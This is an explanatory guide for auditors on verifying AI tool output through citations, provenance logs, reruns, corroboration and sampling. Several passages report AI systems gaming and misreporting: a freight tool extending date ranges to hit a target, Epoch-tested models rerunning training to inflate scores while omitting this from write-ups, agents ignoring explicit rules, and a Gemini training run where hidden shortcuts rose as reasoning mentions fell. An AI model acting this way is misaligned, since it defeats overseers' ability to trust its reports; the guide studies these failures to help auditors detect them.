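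Some tools write notes and then cite them. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI tool that reviews scientific papers this way. When two people checked 120 points from its reviews, they found that the notes supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the cited notes were true to the paper under review. An auditor who checked the reviews only against the notes would have passed almost every point. Many of the errors came from reading the wrong row or column of a table, and 60% of those errors were in tables with several levels of headings or merged cells. Accounts contain many such tables.

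### Tests in medicine, news and web search

Studies in other fields show that a real source can fall well short of supporting the claim it is cited for. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that a medical AI tool gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed no fabricated references. They did not test whether the references supported the tool's statements.

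In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether cited sources support LLMs' medical claims, using seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of answers. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its statements lacked support. Independent assessments by doctors confirmed the results.

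For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, had journalists from 22 broadcasters rate 2,709 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of the answers, such as a missing source or one that did not support the claim. The rate was 72% for Gemini and under 25% for each of the others. In one answer, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact, changed the wording of a quotation from it, and linked to another organisation's video that contained none of the information.

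BBC journalists found a significant problem of some kind in 37% of the assistants' answers that they rated, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, did better than most of these systems. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, compared 98,020 claims from March and April 2026 with the pages cited for them. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%. An auditor has to resolve the conflicts because they are contrary evidence, whereas the claims that the pages did not address are left without support. Xu and colleagues also found that a source's quality had little to do with whether it supported the claim, so a citation to a respected publisher needs the same check as any other.

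### Vouching the statements, tracing the omissions

An auditor who follows a citation is vouching, which means starting from a claim and checking its source. This check cannot reveal what the tool left out. Citation recall cannot reveal omissions either, because it counts only the statements in the output.

Suppose an AI tool reads the letters from a company's lawyers and lists seven legal disputes, each with a correct citation. Citation precision and recall are both 100%. If the letters mention nine disputes, the auditor can find the other two only by starting from the letters and checking that each dispute is on the list. Doing this for every letter would cancel most of the time saved, but the auditor can read a selection in full. If a dispute is missing from the list, the tool may have missed others.

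An auditor also needs to search the source when a model reports that something is missing from it. In 132 of the 402 contradicted claims from Codex in the study by Luo and colleagues, Codex reported that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the documents. One memo listed Home Depot's comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three places, although the figure, 0.8%, was in the earnings release. Conversely, when Nandula asked the ten models for figures that were missing from the pages supplied, they invented 73 answers that passed every check.

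A citation can support a statement exactly and still point to a poor source. If the freight tool had written that carriers kept their prices unchanged and cited a memo in which the logistics manager said so, the citation would be correct, even though the carriers' contracts show a price rise.

### The two citations for freight

The freight sentence has six parts, and the two citations cover only two of them.

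| Part | Citation | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| This year's freight cost is £5.6m | Freight account in the ledger | A balance of £5,600,000, which includes £180,000 of January invoices |
| Last year's freight cost was £5.0m | None | The audited accounts agree |
| Cost rose 12% | None | Correct for the recorded amounts, but about 8% after correction |
| Shipments rose 12% | Shipping file | 112,000 rows, of which 6,000 are for the following January |
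| The extra shipments caused the rise | None | They explain £300,000 of the £600,000 |
| The recorded amount is reasonable | None | It is £180,000 too high |

A program that only looked for the cited figures would accept both citations, giving 100% precision and 33% recall (2 ÷ 6). An auditor who read the dates in the file would reject the citation for shipments, reducing precision to 50% and recall to 17%. The file also has no rows for last year, so it could not support a percentage rise by itself.

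The ledger citation is accurate, but it only leads back to the recorded total that the auditor is testing, so most of the vouching remains to be done. To vouch the £5.6m properly, the auditor has to trace the balance to the carriers' invoices, and the invoices to the shipment records. The auditor can identify the January invoices only at that last step.

More citations would help with last year's cost, but not with the last two parts of the claim. No record in the company's files states that the extra shipments caused the rise, or that the amount is reasonable. The tool inferred both, and it can cite real records for the shipments and the rise without supporting the connection between them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a research system with citation precision and recall of about 85%. Its remaining errors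 were mostly unsupported connections and inaccurate paraphrases, and seldom invented sources. *FinLFQA* (2025), a set of test questions about financial reports, scores the supporting evidence separately from the intermediate steps that lead to the answer. An auditor also needs to assess the two separately.

### A routine for checking citations

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health information, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. After some preparation, an auditor can answer these in order and then search for omissions.

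1. **Find out how the tool makes its citations.** Once per version of the tool is usually enough. If software already rejects invented sources, the auditor can spend the time on support instead.
2. **List the statements that need support before opening any source.** Include causes, judgements and statements of absence, and mark those without a citation. Someone who starts from the citations will tend to overlook the statements that have none.
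3. **Open the original record.** Go to the company's system or the publisher's site, because the tool's notes or copy may contain its reading errors. If the record does not exist, reject the citation and treat the rest of the output with more suspicion.
4. **Confirm that it is the right record.** Check the company, period, account and version.
5. **Read around the passage.** Look at the column headings, units, footnotes and any exceptions in the next sentence.
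6. **Compare the passage with the whole statement.** Note whether it supports all of it, supports part of it, contradicts it or does not address it. Partial support leaves the remainder without any.
7. **Judge whether the source is good enough for the intended use.** A manager's memo may be enough for planning questions and too weak for a conclusion about the accounts.
8. **Trace from the source to the output.** Pick items from the records and look for them in the tool's answer, especially when the claim is that something is complete or absent.
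9. **List the calculations, causes and judgements that remain.** These need recalculation or other evidence, whatever the quality of the citations.

The auditor should check every citation behind a claim that will support a conclusion. A long report may have too many citations to check, and then the auditor has to choose a sample.

A claim missing from its cited source may still be true. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) checked AI-written reports on companies' shares for the bank JPMorganChase. They counted such claims separately from claims that they could not verify anywhere. An auditor can look for support elsewhere in the records and drop the claim if there is none.

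Asking the tool for a better citation instead is risky. Nandula gave models a second attempt whenever an answer failed a check, and told them which check it had failed. Accuracy rose by at most 3.9 percentage points, and the number of wrong answers that passed every check did not fall for any model. Microsoft's Phi-4 retried 177 answers, and 16 of them became wrong answers that passed. On a retry, a model can make a wrong figure pass by citing another line that happens to contain it, so the auditor should check a replacement citation from scratch.

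## Find out how the figures were produced and run them again

The citation for "shipments rose 12%" leads to a file of 112,000 rows, but an auditor can't tell from it why the file has that many. To find out, the auditor needs a provenance record, which lists the data, software, steps and people that produced an output. With a good record, the auditor can trace a figure from its source to the claim and repeat the steps in between.

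### What the record has to hold

For the freight figures, the record needs eight items.

| Item | In the freight example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | The shipping records as they stood on the day of the export | Staff correct some records later, and the count no longer matches |
| Query or code | The instruction that selected the rows, with its start and end dates | Nobody notices that the dates run into January |
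| Model and version | The exact model, its version and its settings | An update changes the answers and the auditor cannot tell why |
| Prompts | The auditor's request and any instructions that the firm or supplier added | A leading question looks like a neutral one |
| Tool calls | Every export and calculation, including abandoned ones | Only the last attempt is visible |
| Intermediate outputs | The result of each step | The auditor can see that the answer is wrong but not where it went wrong |
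| Time | When each step ran | The auditor cannot tell whether the tool had the ledger balance before it counted shipments |
| Person | Who started the run and who supplied the data | There is nobody to ask |

Prompts and intermediate outputs need particular care when an AI agent works through many steps. The FRC warns that information can become distorted as it passes between components, even when each component works properly. An agent's goal can also drift as software compresses earlier text to save space. An auditor who has only the original request cannot tell what instructions the model had ten steps later, so the record should include the text the model received at each step.

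The record should include the model's version because a change of version can affect how consistently a model performs (*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, 2025). OpenAI offers "pinned" versions that it promises not to change in ways that affect the output. Pinning removes one source of change, but only while the supplier keeps the old version available.

### Entities, activities and agents

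In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general model for provenance records. PROV describes the history of a thing in terms of entities, activities and agents. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file, a ledger balance or a sentence. An *activity*, such as an export or a calculation, takes place over time and uses or generates entities. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity.

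PROV gives the links between entities, activities and agents fixed names, such as "used", "was generated by" and "was associated with", so that software can follow the links backwards from a claim. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV to AI agents and treats their prompts and responses as entities. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes a system that stores each call to a language model as an activity, with the prompt as the entity it used and the response as the entity it generated.

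Suppose a junior auditor started the freight tool on 3 February. The tool is then the agent for every step and acts on the junior auditor's behalf. This is a short provenance chain for the 112,000 shipments:

| Step | Activity | Used | Generated |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up this year's cost | Freight account in the ledger | £5.6m |
| 2 | Divide the cost by last year's average | £5.6m and £50 | A target of 112,000 |
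| 3 | Export shipments from 1 January to 31 December | Shipping system | 106,000 rows |
| 4 | Extend the export to 14 January | Shipping system and the target | 110,000 rows |
| 5 | Extend the export to 21 January | Shipping system and the target | 112,000 rows |
| 6 | Calculate both increases | £5.6m and £5.0m; 112,000 and 100,000 shipments | 12% and 12% |
| 7 | Write the sentence | The results of steps 1 and 6 | The freight claim |

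The correct count, 106,000, is at step 3. The tool had it and replaced it.

The auditor can also use the chain to test whether two figures are independent, by tracing each one back to see whether they share a source. The cost traces back to the ledger at step 1. The shipment count traces back to step 5, then to the target at step 2, and then to the ledger, so the two figures are not independent.

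This works only because step 5 lists the target among its inputs. Many systems would record only that the export used the shipping system, and then the paths would never meet. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, separates what influenced an output from what supports it. The ledger balance influenced the export's end date, but it is not evidence for the number of shipments. A record needs both kinds of link, because an auditor cannot reconstruct how the tool worked from the supporting evidence alone.

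The PROV format does not check whether its entries are true. If someone asks a language model afterwards how it got a figure, it could write a tidy chain of steps that never took place. Wang and colleagues suggest noting how each record was produced and what protects it from later changes. An auditor can give more weight to a record that ordinary software wrote while the steps were running.

### Data lineage systems

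Many large organisations run data lineage software, which maps how data move between systems. It usually builds the map from database queries and the logs of scheduled jobs. An auditor can use the map to find which tables feed a figure in a management report, and whether anyone changed any of them during the year.

Most of these maps cover tables and columns but not individual rows. In the freight example, the 106,000-row file and the 112,000-row file would have the same lineage because both came from the same table in the shipping system. The maps can also miss manual steps. If somebody downloads a table, edits it in a spreadsheet and loads it into another system, the software may show two unconnected tables or leave out the spreadsheet.

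### Logs of what an agent did

A log of an agent's steps is closer to what an auditor needs, because it lists the prompts, the tool calls and their results in order. A log written by the software that runs the tools is good evidence that those calls took place and returned those results.

An agent's instructions are much weaker evidence of what it did than its tool calls. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that ignored explicit rules on how long to spend exploring, how often to get reviews from an AI tool and how long a paper could be. If a firm instructs an agent to use only shipments from the financial year, the auditor still has to check the dates in the tool call.

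Logs can be incomplete too, because a system may record the final call but drop the failed ones, or keep only the first thousand characters of a long result. Someone with access may also edit the log afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed reported any means of detecting such edits. Their survey followed citations from 15 chosen works, so other systems may do better.

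### Compare the write-up with the log

Research by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, shows how much a write-up can leave out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent an AI training method better than a strong existing one.

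Neither model got close to the result of a recent human method. Both instead repeated almost identical training runs, so that chance variation made a useless method look better. In its log, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measurements. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns.

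A little arithmetic shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose that a tool can count shipments in ten unrelated ways, and each has a 10% chance of matching the rise in cost by luck. The chance that at least one matches is:

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

A reader who knows about the other nine counts would give little weight to a report that gives only the matching one, though the report looks like good support on its own.

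A write-up can also omit the source of its method. In a follow-up test, the newer GPT-6 Astra based its method on the human one, which it had apparently learned in training. The write-up did not mention the human method, although the model had searched the code for that method's name.

An audit tool has a simpler job than the AI research Epoch tested, but a tool that has to explain a cost increase must also reach a result, and the freight tool did so by changing the dates. An auditor who relies on an AI write-up should therefore compare the number of attempts in the log with the number in the write-up, and ask for a reason wherever the tool discarded a result.

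### Fingerprints

An auditor also needs to know that the files in the record are the ones the tool used. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can establish this. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

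If the auditor stores the shipping file's fingerprint on 3 February and gets the same fingerprint in May, the file is identical. A different fingerprint means that something changed, but the change may be harmless. For example, opening a spreadsheet and saving it again can change the fingerprint without changing any figures.

A fingerprint can only detect changes made after it was taken, so the 112,000-row file would still have a valid one. The check also fails if the same person can replace both the file and the stored fingerprint, so the auditor should keep the fingerprint where the file's owner cannot access it.

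Some logs include the fingerprint of each entry in the next entry. Anyone who edits an old entry has to rebuild every later one to keep the fingerprints consistent, and a copy of the latest fingerprint held elsewhere would expose the change. The log will still be missing any step that the software never recorded.

### Signed histories

A digital signature can identify who made a file, which a fingerprint cannot do. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a standard for signed file histories, which it calls Content Credentials. The standard is used mainly in cameras, image editors and AI image generators, but it also works for PDF documents.

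The program that creates or edits a file attaches a list of statements about it, such as which software made it and how it was later edited. The program adds a fingerprint of the content to the list and signs the list with a secret key. The auditor's software checks the signature, the certificate that links the key to its owner, and the fingerprint. If all three pass, the auditor knows that the holder of that key signed those statements and that the content has not changed since.

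Signed histories can fail in several ways. Taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can strip the credentials, so a file without them may still be genuine. Someone may sign with a stolen key. Most importantly for an auditor, the signer may sign something false.

Even if every carrier signed its invoices, none of the checks would show that the £180,000 of January invoices in the freight account are in the wrong year. The invoices came from the carriers, nobody altered them, and they charge the right price for real deliveries.

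### Run the saved code again

Reperformance is the auditing term for independently repeating a calculation or procedure. AI tools often write code to do their calculations, and the auditor can save and rerun that code.

Rerunning the freight tool's last export on the saved data returns 112,000 rows every time, which confirms that the number came from the data. But the rerun uses the same end date, so it repeats the error. The auditor can find the mistake by reading the dates in the query. Writing a new query for the ledger period, which returns 106,000 rows, is better because only that check is independent of the settings the tool used.

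Saved code can give a different answer when it is rerun if the data or software it depends on has changed. If the auditor reruns the export on the live shipping system in May, and warehouse staff have since corrected the dispatch dates of 25 shipments, the count may differ. A saved copy of the data, with its fingerprint, lets the auditor tell a change in the data from a change in the code. Updated software libraries and random numbers generated without a fixed starting point can also change the result.

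An exact match can also mislead. If the tool had written 112,000 into its code as a fixed value, the code would reproduce the figure without counting anything. The auditor should also compare the saved code with the code in the log, because a tool may tidy its code after the run and introduce a difference.

### Run the prompt again

Rerunning a prompt is less predictable. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word (or part of a word), then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable word, so identical prompts should give identical answers.

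In practice, repeated runs of the same prompt often give different answers, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes. A hosted service processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change how the computer rounds numbers. When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the text after it may then differ. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

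That result comes from *LLM Output Drift*, a 2025 study by Khatchadourian and Franco, two IBM employees. They tested five models on three financial tasks: answering questions about three banks' annual filings, writing client messages in a fixed format, and writing SQL database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, for 480 runs in total, and measured how often the output was identical, character for character.

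At temperature zero, two small models, Granite 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, gave identical output every time, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in 12.5% of runs. On the questions about filings, consistency was 75% for Llama 3.3 70B and 56% for Mistral Medium. Raising the temperature to 0.2 left the database queries unchanged, but consistency on the filings fell to between 25% and 75%.

Sixteen runs give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the 12.5% figure is 3.5% to 36%. By the same method, 16 identical answers out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as 81%.

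The conclusion that small models are more consistent is also doubtful. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeated multiple-choice questions and found that models with 50 to 80 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) were much more consistent than models with 2 to 8 billion. The different tests may explain part of the conflict, since a long text can vary in far more places than a choice between a few options. An auditor cannot infer a tool's consistency from the size of its model and will have to measure it.

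The auditor also doesn't need identical wording across runs. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that runs need to match only in the properties that the process relies on. For the freight claim, these are the cost, the two shipment counts, the dates and the stated cause. If one run produces "freight rose 12%" and another "freight costs increased by 12%", the auditor can ignore the difference.

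The tolerance for differences between runs should be based on the audit's materiality. Khatchadourian and Franco treat numbers within 5% of each other as the same, and link this to accounting materiality. On a freight cost of £5.6m, 5% is £280,000, which is more than the £200,000 materiality in this example. Under that rule, two runs could differ by a material amount and still count as consistent.

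When a language model also designs the analysis, the design itself can vary between runs. With freight, one run might explain the cost by shipments and the next by weight. *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025) gave several language models the same prompt five times under fixed settings, asking them to propose statistical models of how people choose between options. The quality of the proposals varied from run to run, although the language models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

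### How many reruns, and what they prove

A few matching runs are weak evidence that a tool is consistent. If a tool gives a different figure in 10% of its runs, and the runs are independent, five runs will all agree 59% of the time (0.9^5). An auditor needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a different figure at least once. A program can easily make and compare 29 runs of a short prompt, but 29 runs of a long agent task may cost more than checking the figures by hand.

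An answer can be the same in every run and still be wrong. The freight tool works backwards from the ledger, so it would probably report 112,000 shipments each time. Variation is more informative. If three runs give three different causes for the same cost increase, at least two of the explanations are wrong or incomplete.

The FRC suggests having a model attempt a task several times, then having a person or another model select the best attempt or combine them. This reduces the effect of chance on the answer, but it can reproduce the problem that Epoch found if "best" means closest to the recorded amount. The auditor should set the rule for choosing before the first run and keep every attempt.

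Where possible, the simplest approach is to have the model write a query or formula once, then check, save and rerun it. The model may write something different next time, but the auditor no longer depends on the model to reproduce the figures.

### What the model's reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a working paper to an auditor. The FRC suggests that a tool's output may include this reasoning, with references to the information considered, so that users are less likely to misinterpret the result. For example, the reasoning could show that a contract tool looked only for leases.

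That use is sensible, but it doesn't make the text a reliable account of how the model reached its answer. The model generates its reasoning the same way as the rest of its output, and training can change what it writes without changing what it does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a case of this in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes. In a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) also reached the model's written reasoning by accident. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

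If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence in the other run. The run was not part of any production model, so the percentages do not apply to Gemini 4 Argon or to a particular audit tool. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

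Like Google, Anthropic has done this by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to such pressure in about 8% of training episodes, and this was at least its second such incident. An audit firm usually cannot find out how a supplier trained its model. Some products show users a summary of the reasoning, which can also leave things out.

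The reasoning can still be evidence against a claim, and an admission of a problem is a good reason to investigate. In the Epoch experiment, the models' logs contained statements that the reruns would inflate their scores. If the freight tool's reasoning had contained "the year's shipments fall short of 112,000, so extend the dates", the auditor would have found the error at once. If it had contained "I counted the year's shipments and found 112,000", the auditor would still have needed to check the exports in the log. A reassuring account should carry about as much weight as an unsupported answer from a manager.

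### What each kind of support covers

The table compares these kinds of support on the five attributes of reliability in the draft ISA 500 of August 2026, and on soundness of inference (whether the conclusion follows from the data). "Partly" means the auditor still has work to do.

| | Citations | Provenance records | Signed files | Reruns | Model explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Partly: the figure matches its source | Partly: each step is open to checking | No | Partly: the calculation, but not the data | No |
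| Completeness | No | Partly: dates, filters and sources | Partly: nobody removed anything after signing | No: a rerun repeats any gap | No |
| Authenticity | Partly: a route to the original record | Partly: the file's history, if the record is protected | Yes, if the key is secure | No | No |
| Absence of bias | No | Partly: discarded attempts and leading prompts | No | Partly: whether other answers were available | No, but may contain an admission |
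| Credibility | Partly: the name of the source | Partly: the people and software involved | Partly: the identity of the signer | No | No |
| Soundness of inference | No | Partly: circular steps | No | No: a rerun repeats any faulty logic | No, but may set out an argument to test |

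## Find independent support and decide how much is enough

Citations, provenance records and reruns begin with the AI tool's own work, so they tend to repeat any mistake in its data. In the freight example, the auditor had to check two records the tool had not used, the warehouse's dispatch log and the carriers' contracts, to find that shipments had risen only 6% and that the price had gone up. Auditors call this corroboration, meaning support from evidence that does not depend on the same source or method.

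The existing ISA 500 notes that corroboration from outside the company may add to the assurance an auditor gets from the company's own records. It can be hard to tell whether two pieces of evidence are independent, especially when a language model wrote one of them.

### Source, method and interest

Two sources are independent if different people made the records, from different observations. Warehouse staff keep the dispatch log and finance staff keep the ledger, which meets the first condition. But the shipping file for the ledger period and the dispatch log agree exactly, at 106,000 shipments. That could mean staff kept both carefully, or that both take their numbers from the same system. If they share a system, a shipment that never received a number would be missing from both.

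The carriers' own records don't have this problem. The auditor can ask the four carriers in writing how many shipments each collected between 1 January and 31 December. Auditors call this an external confirmation. The IAASB is considering how technology affects such requests, according to its *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*.

A second method can reveal an error that repeating the first would miss. Recounting the rows in the dispatch log would give 106,000 again, even if somebody had deleted some of them. Subtracting the first shipment number from the last gave 106,040, and the auditor then had to explain the difference of 40. Both methods used the same log, though, so they share any weakness in how the warehouse numbers its shipments.

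A source's interest matters because people are more likely to make mistakes, or shade the truth, in their own favor. A carrier wants to be paid, so it is unlikely to leave a delivery off its statement but might include one that never took place. Its statement is therefore better evidence that no bills are missing than that every bill is correct. A customer's signature on a proof of delivery is more useful for checking that a bill is correct, since customers rarely gain by confirming deliveries they did not receive.

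The people who wrote the AI tool's instructions and chose which answer to pass on may, unlike the tool itself, have a bonus to protect, so their interest is the one to consider.

### Support that shares one origin

An audit file can contain several documents that agree and still hold only one piece of evidence. Suppose the auditor has collected these items about freight:

| Item | Origin | What it adds |
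|---|---|---|
| The AI tool's sentence | The ledger, and a shipping file extended to match it | Nothing: this is the claim under test |
| A report to the directors showing freight of £5.6m | The ledger | Nothing about whether £5.6m is right |
| A spreadsheet showing £50 per shipment | The ledger and the same shipping file | Nothing |
| An email from the finance manager blaming higher volume | The AI tool's sentence | Nothing |
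| The dispatch log | Warehouse staff | A separate count of shipments |
| The carriers' contracts | The carriers and the company | The price per shipment |

The first four items agree with one another because they all come from the ledger. This is hardest to recognise in the email, which looks like the view of a person who knows the business. The auditor can ask the manager how they know and which record they looked at. The answer "the system told us" adds no evidence, but if the manager remembers hiring a Saturday shift in June to cope with the extra orders, the auditor has something new to check in the payroll records.

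The value of a second check depends on how far its failures overlap with those of the first. Suppose two checks each miss one material error in five. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If the second check always fails when the first does, the figure stays at 20%. Between these extremes it depends on the correlation *r* between the misses:

chance that both miss = 0.2² + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8

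With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 12%, so moderately related checks lose half the benefit. An auditor will rarely know *r*, but tracing each item back to its source usually shows whether *r* is close to 0 or 1.

### Look for evidence against the claim

An auditor who looks only for support will usually find some. Two changes to the international standards address this. The revised fraud standard, ISA 240, requires auditors to design and perform procedures without a bias towards evidence that corroborates or contradicts management, according to the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025). The draft ISA 330 of August 2026 has a similar rule for the auditor's responses to assessed risks in general, which AUASB summarises as a ban on bias towards corroborating evidence or towards excluding contradictory evidence.

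A practical way to follow these rules is to ask what the records would contain if the claim were false. If more shipments fully explained the rise in freight cost, the price per shipment would match last year's, so a higher price on the carriers' invoices would contradict the claim. If £5.6m were the right cost for the year, every invoice behind it would be for a shipment made during the year, so the auditor should look for invoices with later shipment dates. Those two searches would have found the price rise and the £180,000 of January invoices.

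The wording of a request to an AI tool also affects what it returns. Asking it to "find documents that explain why freight rose with volume" encourages it to retrieve whatever resembles the explanation. Asking it to "list the ways in which £5.6m could be wrong, and the record that would reveal each" gives the auditor a list of things to test. The list is not evidence and may omit the most important item, but a bad suggestion wastes only a little time.

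The number of documents for and against a claim is a poor guide to whether the evidence is enough. One invoice for a delivery on 9 January is enough to disprove the claim that all the recorded bills belong to the year, however many others have the right date. The auditor then has to find out how many other recorded bills belong to a different year and how much they add up to.

### Ask a second model

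Some firms have a second AI model repeat or review the first one's work. The FRC supports this in its guidance, reasoning that different models may have different capabilities and biases, so one can notice problems that another misses. It says that even the same model can usefully review its own output if its instructions give it different priorities.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each check 1,000 statements and each gets 100 wrong.

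| Out of 1,000 statements | Independent errors | Second model repeats half of the first model's errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | At most 10 | 50 |
| The models disagree | At least 180 | 100 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | At most 1.2% | 5.6% |

If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 10 statements. They agree on all 10 only if they always pick the same wrong answer, so at most 10 of the 820 agreed answers are wrong, or 1.2%. In the other column, the second model repeats 50 of the first one's errors and gets the other 50 statements right. Its other 50 errors are on statements the first model got right. The models therefore agree on 900 statements and are wrong on 50 of them.

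Claims on which the models agree still have a lower error rate than one model's 10%, but in the second case the reduction is less than half. An auditor who investigated only the disagreements would find at least 90 of the first model's errors in the first case and 50 in the second.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

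The 60% figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it cannot replace the "half" in the table. To use it, the auditor also needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first is. If that happened half the time, and the two models gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they would agree on a wrong answer for 30 of the 1,000 statements, or 3.4% of the statements they agree on.

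*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, which is a problem for any tool in which one model approves another's work. Later that year, *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, tested more than 70 models on requests with no single right answer and found that different models often gave strikingly similar responses. A question about why a cost rose can be almost as open. If two models both suggest higher volume, they may only share a tendency to give that answer.

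All three studies used models older than those in current audit tools, and multiple-choice questions are very different from ledgers. A firm can measure the overlap in its own models' errors by running both models on test cases with known answers and counting how many of the first model's errors the second repeats.

These results limit the FRC's argument but don't refute it. A second model does catch errors, and the FRC presents it as one way to improve a tool's output, alongside testing, staff training and human review. The research is a stronger reason to question an auditor who counts two matching answers as two pieces of evidence.

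For the freight claim, a second model given the same 112,000-row file would also count 112,000 shipments, which would confirm only what the file contains. The second model would help only if the auditor gave it the question without the first model's answer, the original records instead of the export, and the dates the ledger covers.

### How many statements to check

When an AI tool produces hundreds of routine statements, the auditor may have time to check only some of them. If the auditor picks those at random, a standard calculation can use the number of errors found to estimate how many of the remaining statements are wrong.

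Suppose that 5% of all the statements are wrong. The chance that 59 randomly chosen ones contain no errors is:

0.95^59 = 4.8%

So if the auditor checks 59 and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If there is one error, the sample has to be larger, because a tool with a 5% error rate would produce no more than one error in 59 statements quite often. The auditor needs 93:

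0.95^93 + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95^92 = 5.0%

| Errors found | Sample for an error rate below 5% | Sample for an error rate below 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These numbers assume a large set of statements. For a report with only 200, the auditor would need 51 instead of 59.

The auditor should decide on the sample size and on what counts as an error before starting. Suppose the auditor accepts a tool if 59 statements contain no errors, but after finding one error extends the sample to 93 and accepts the tool if there are no more. A tool with a 5% error rate would then pass 7.5% of the time, so the auditor would no longer have 95% confidence. The auditor also has to choose the statements at random from everything they want to rely on. If all 59 come from one report, the auditor learns a lot about that report but little about the next ten, because errors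 tend to cluster.

A tool with a low error rate can still make a material error. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 statements and one is wrong, by £300,000. The error rate is 0.1%, but the error exceeds the materiality of £200,000, and a random sample of 59 statements has a 5.9% chance of including it. Auditors usually check every statement that could cause a material error on its own and sample the rest.

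For recorded amounts, auditors can also use monetary unit sampling, in which every pound has the same chance of selection and large items are therefore more likely to be in the sample. With performance materiality of £150,000, the auditor divides by 3 (the factor for 95% confidence when there are no errors) and selects the invoice containing every 50,000th pound:

£5,600,000 ÷ £50,000 = 112 selections

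Any invoice of £50,000 or more will be in the sample. If the ledger lists the £180,000 of January invoices one after another, at least three selections will fall among them. The prices on those invoices are correct, so the auditor would still have to check the shipment dates.

### Sample the sources to find omissions

To find omissions, the auditor has to sample from the sources, because a sample of the tool's statements cannot include one that the tool left out, and a sample of recorded pounds cannot include an unrecorded invoice. For example, the auditor could choose 59 collections at random from the carriers' records and look for each one in the dispatch log. If all 59 are there, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the collections are missing from the log.

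Claims that something is absent are harder to support. Suppose a tool reports that none of 500 contracts contains a refund clause, and the auditor reads 59 of them at random and finds none. At 95% confidence, up to 23 of the 500 could still contain one, which may be too many if a single refund could be large.

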